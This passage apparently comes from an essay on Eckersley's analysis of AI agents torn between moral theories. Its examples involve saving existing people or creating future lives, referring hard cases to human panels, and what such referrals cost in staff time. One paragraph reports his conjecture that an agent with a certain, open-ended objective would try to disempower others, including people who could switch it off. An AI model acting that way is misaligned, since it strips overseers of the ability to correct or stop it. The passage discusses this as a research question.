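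Being torn between S and L differs from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would prefer S if it saved 1,001 people instead of 1,000, but a torn agent would still be torn. It might then give up the improved S for L, since L is no worse, and later give up L for the original S, letting one person die for nothing. The designer needs a rule that the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

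Eckersley lists several things a torn agent might do, and admits that none is ideal. Faced with S and L, it could:

- Do nothing, which looks cautious but is worse than S on both views.
- Choose at random, which saves 500 existing people and adds 5,000 new ones on average if the odds are even.
- Search for a better option. It would have to save at least 1,000 existing people and score at least 10,000 on the total view to match S and L on both counts. R doesn't qualify.
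- Ask a person.

If the agent has a probability for each moral theory, Eckersley suggests that it choose the option most likely to be best when that option leads by some margin, and ask for help otherwise. At 90% credence that only existing people count, S leads L by 80 percentage points and the agent picks S. At 55%, the lead is ten points, and it might ask. Increasing the number of possible extra lives doesn't change the lead, because the rule depends only on how likely each option is to be best, not on how much better it would be. This keeps the total view from taking over the agent's decision, but it could also lead the agent to choose a tiny benefit to existing people over an enormous one to future people.

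Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that uncertainty makes powerful agents safer. He suggests that an agent with a certain, open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others who might get in its way, while an agent with uncertain objectives will do so only if they threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could be large, since people who can switch an agent off threaten almost anything it might want. An agent that maximises expected moral value wouldn't count as uncertain in this sense, because its doubts about ethics still produce one complete ranking, with w = 0.1.

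### The price of asking

Referring hard cases to people seems the natural answer for a hospital, but the staff time required depends mainly on how often the agent is torn. Suppose a hospital network's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and is torn on about 1% of them. At 15 minutes each, the referrals take 25 hours, or about a day's work for three people. If the system is torn on about 30%, the network needs more than 90 people. A rate of 30% is conceivable because budgets for fertility treatment, contraception and maternity care all affect who will be born. The designer could refer only cases with high stakes on both views, but would have to set a threshold for each view.

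Delay also does more harm on one view than on the other. If ten of the 1,000 people in danger die every hour, a six-hour meeting causes 60 extra deaths if the panel chooses S, and none if it chooses L. An agent that waits for instructions is therefore not neutral between S and L. It could begin the rescue while the panel meets, if this doesn't rule out L.

The designer also cannot assume that the panel's answers will be good. Eckersley notes that people often miss important ethical principles and tend not to question the software that advises them. A panel that sees "55% in favour of S" may just approve S, so the system should probably present the case without showing its own estimate.

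Training the system on the panel's answers would reduce the number of referrals. But if the system fits a single utility function to those answers, it will end up with a fixed existence weight that the panel never discussed.
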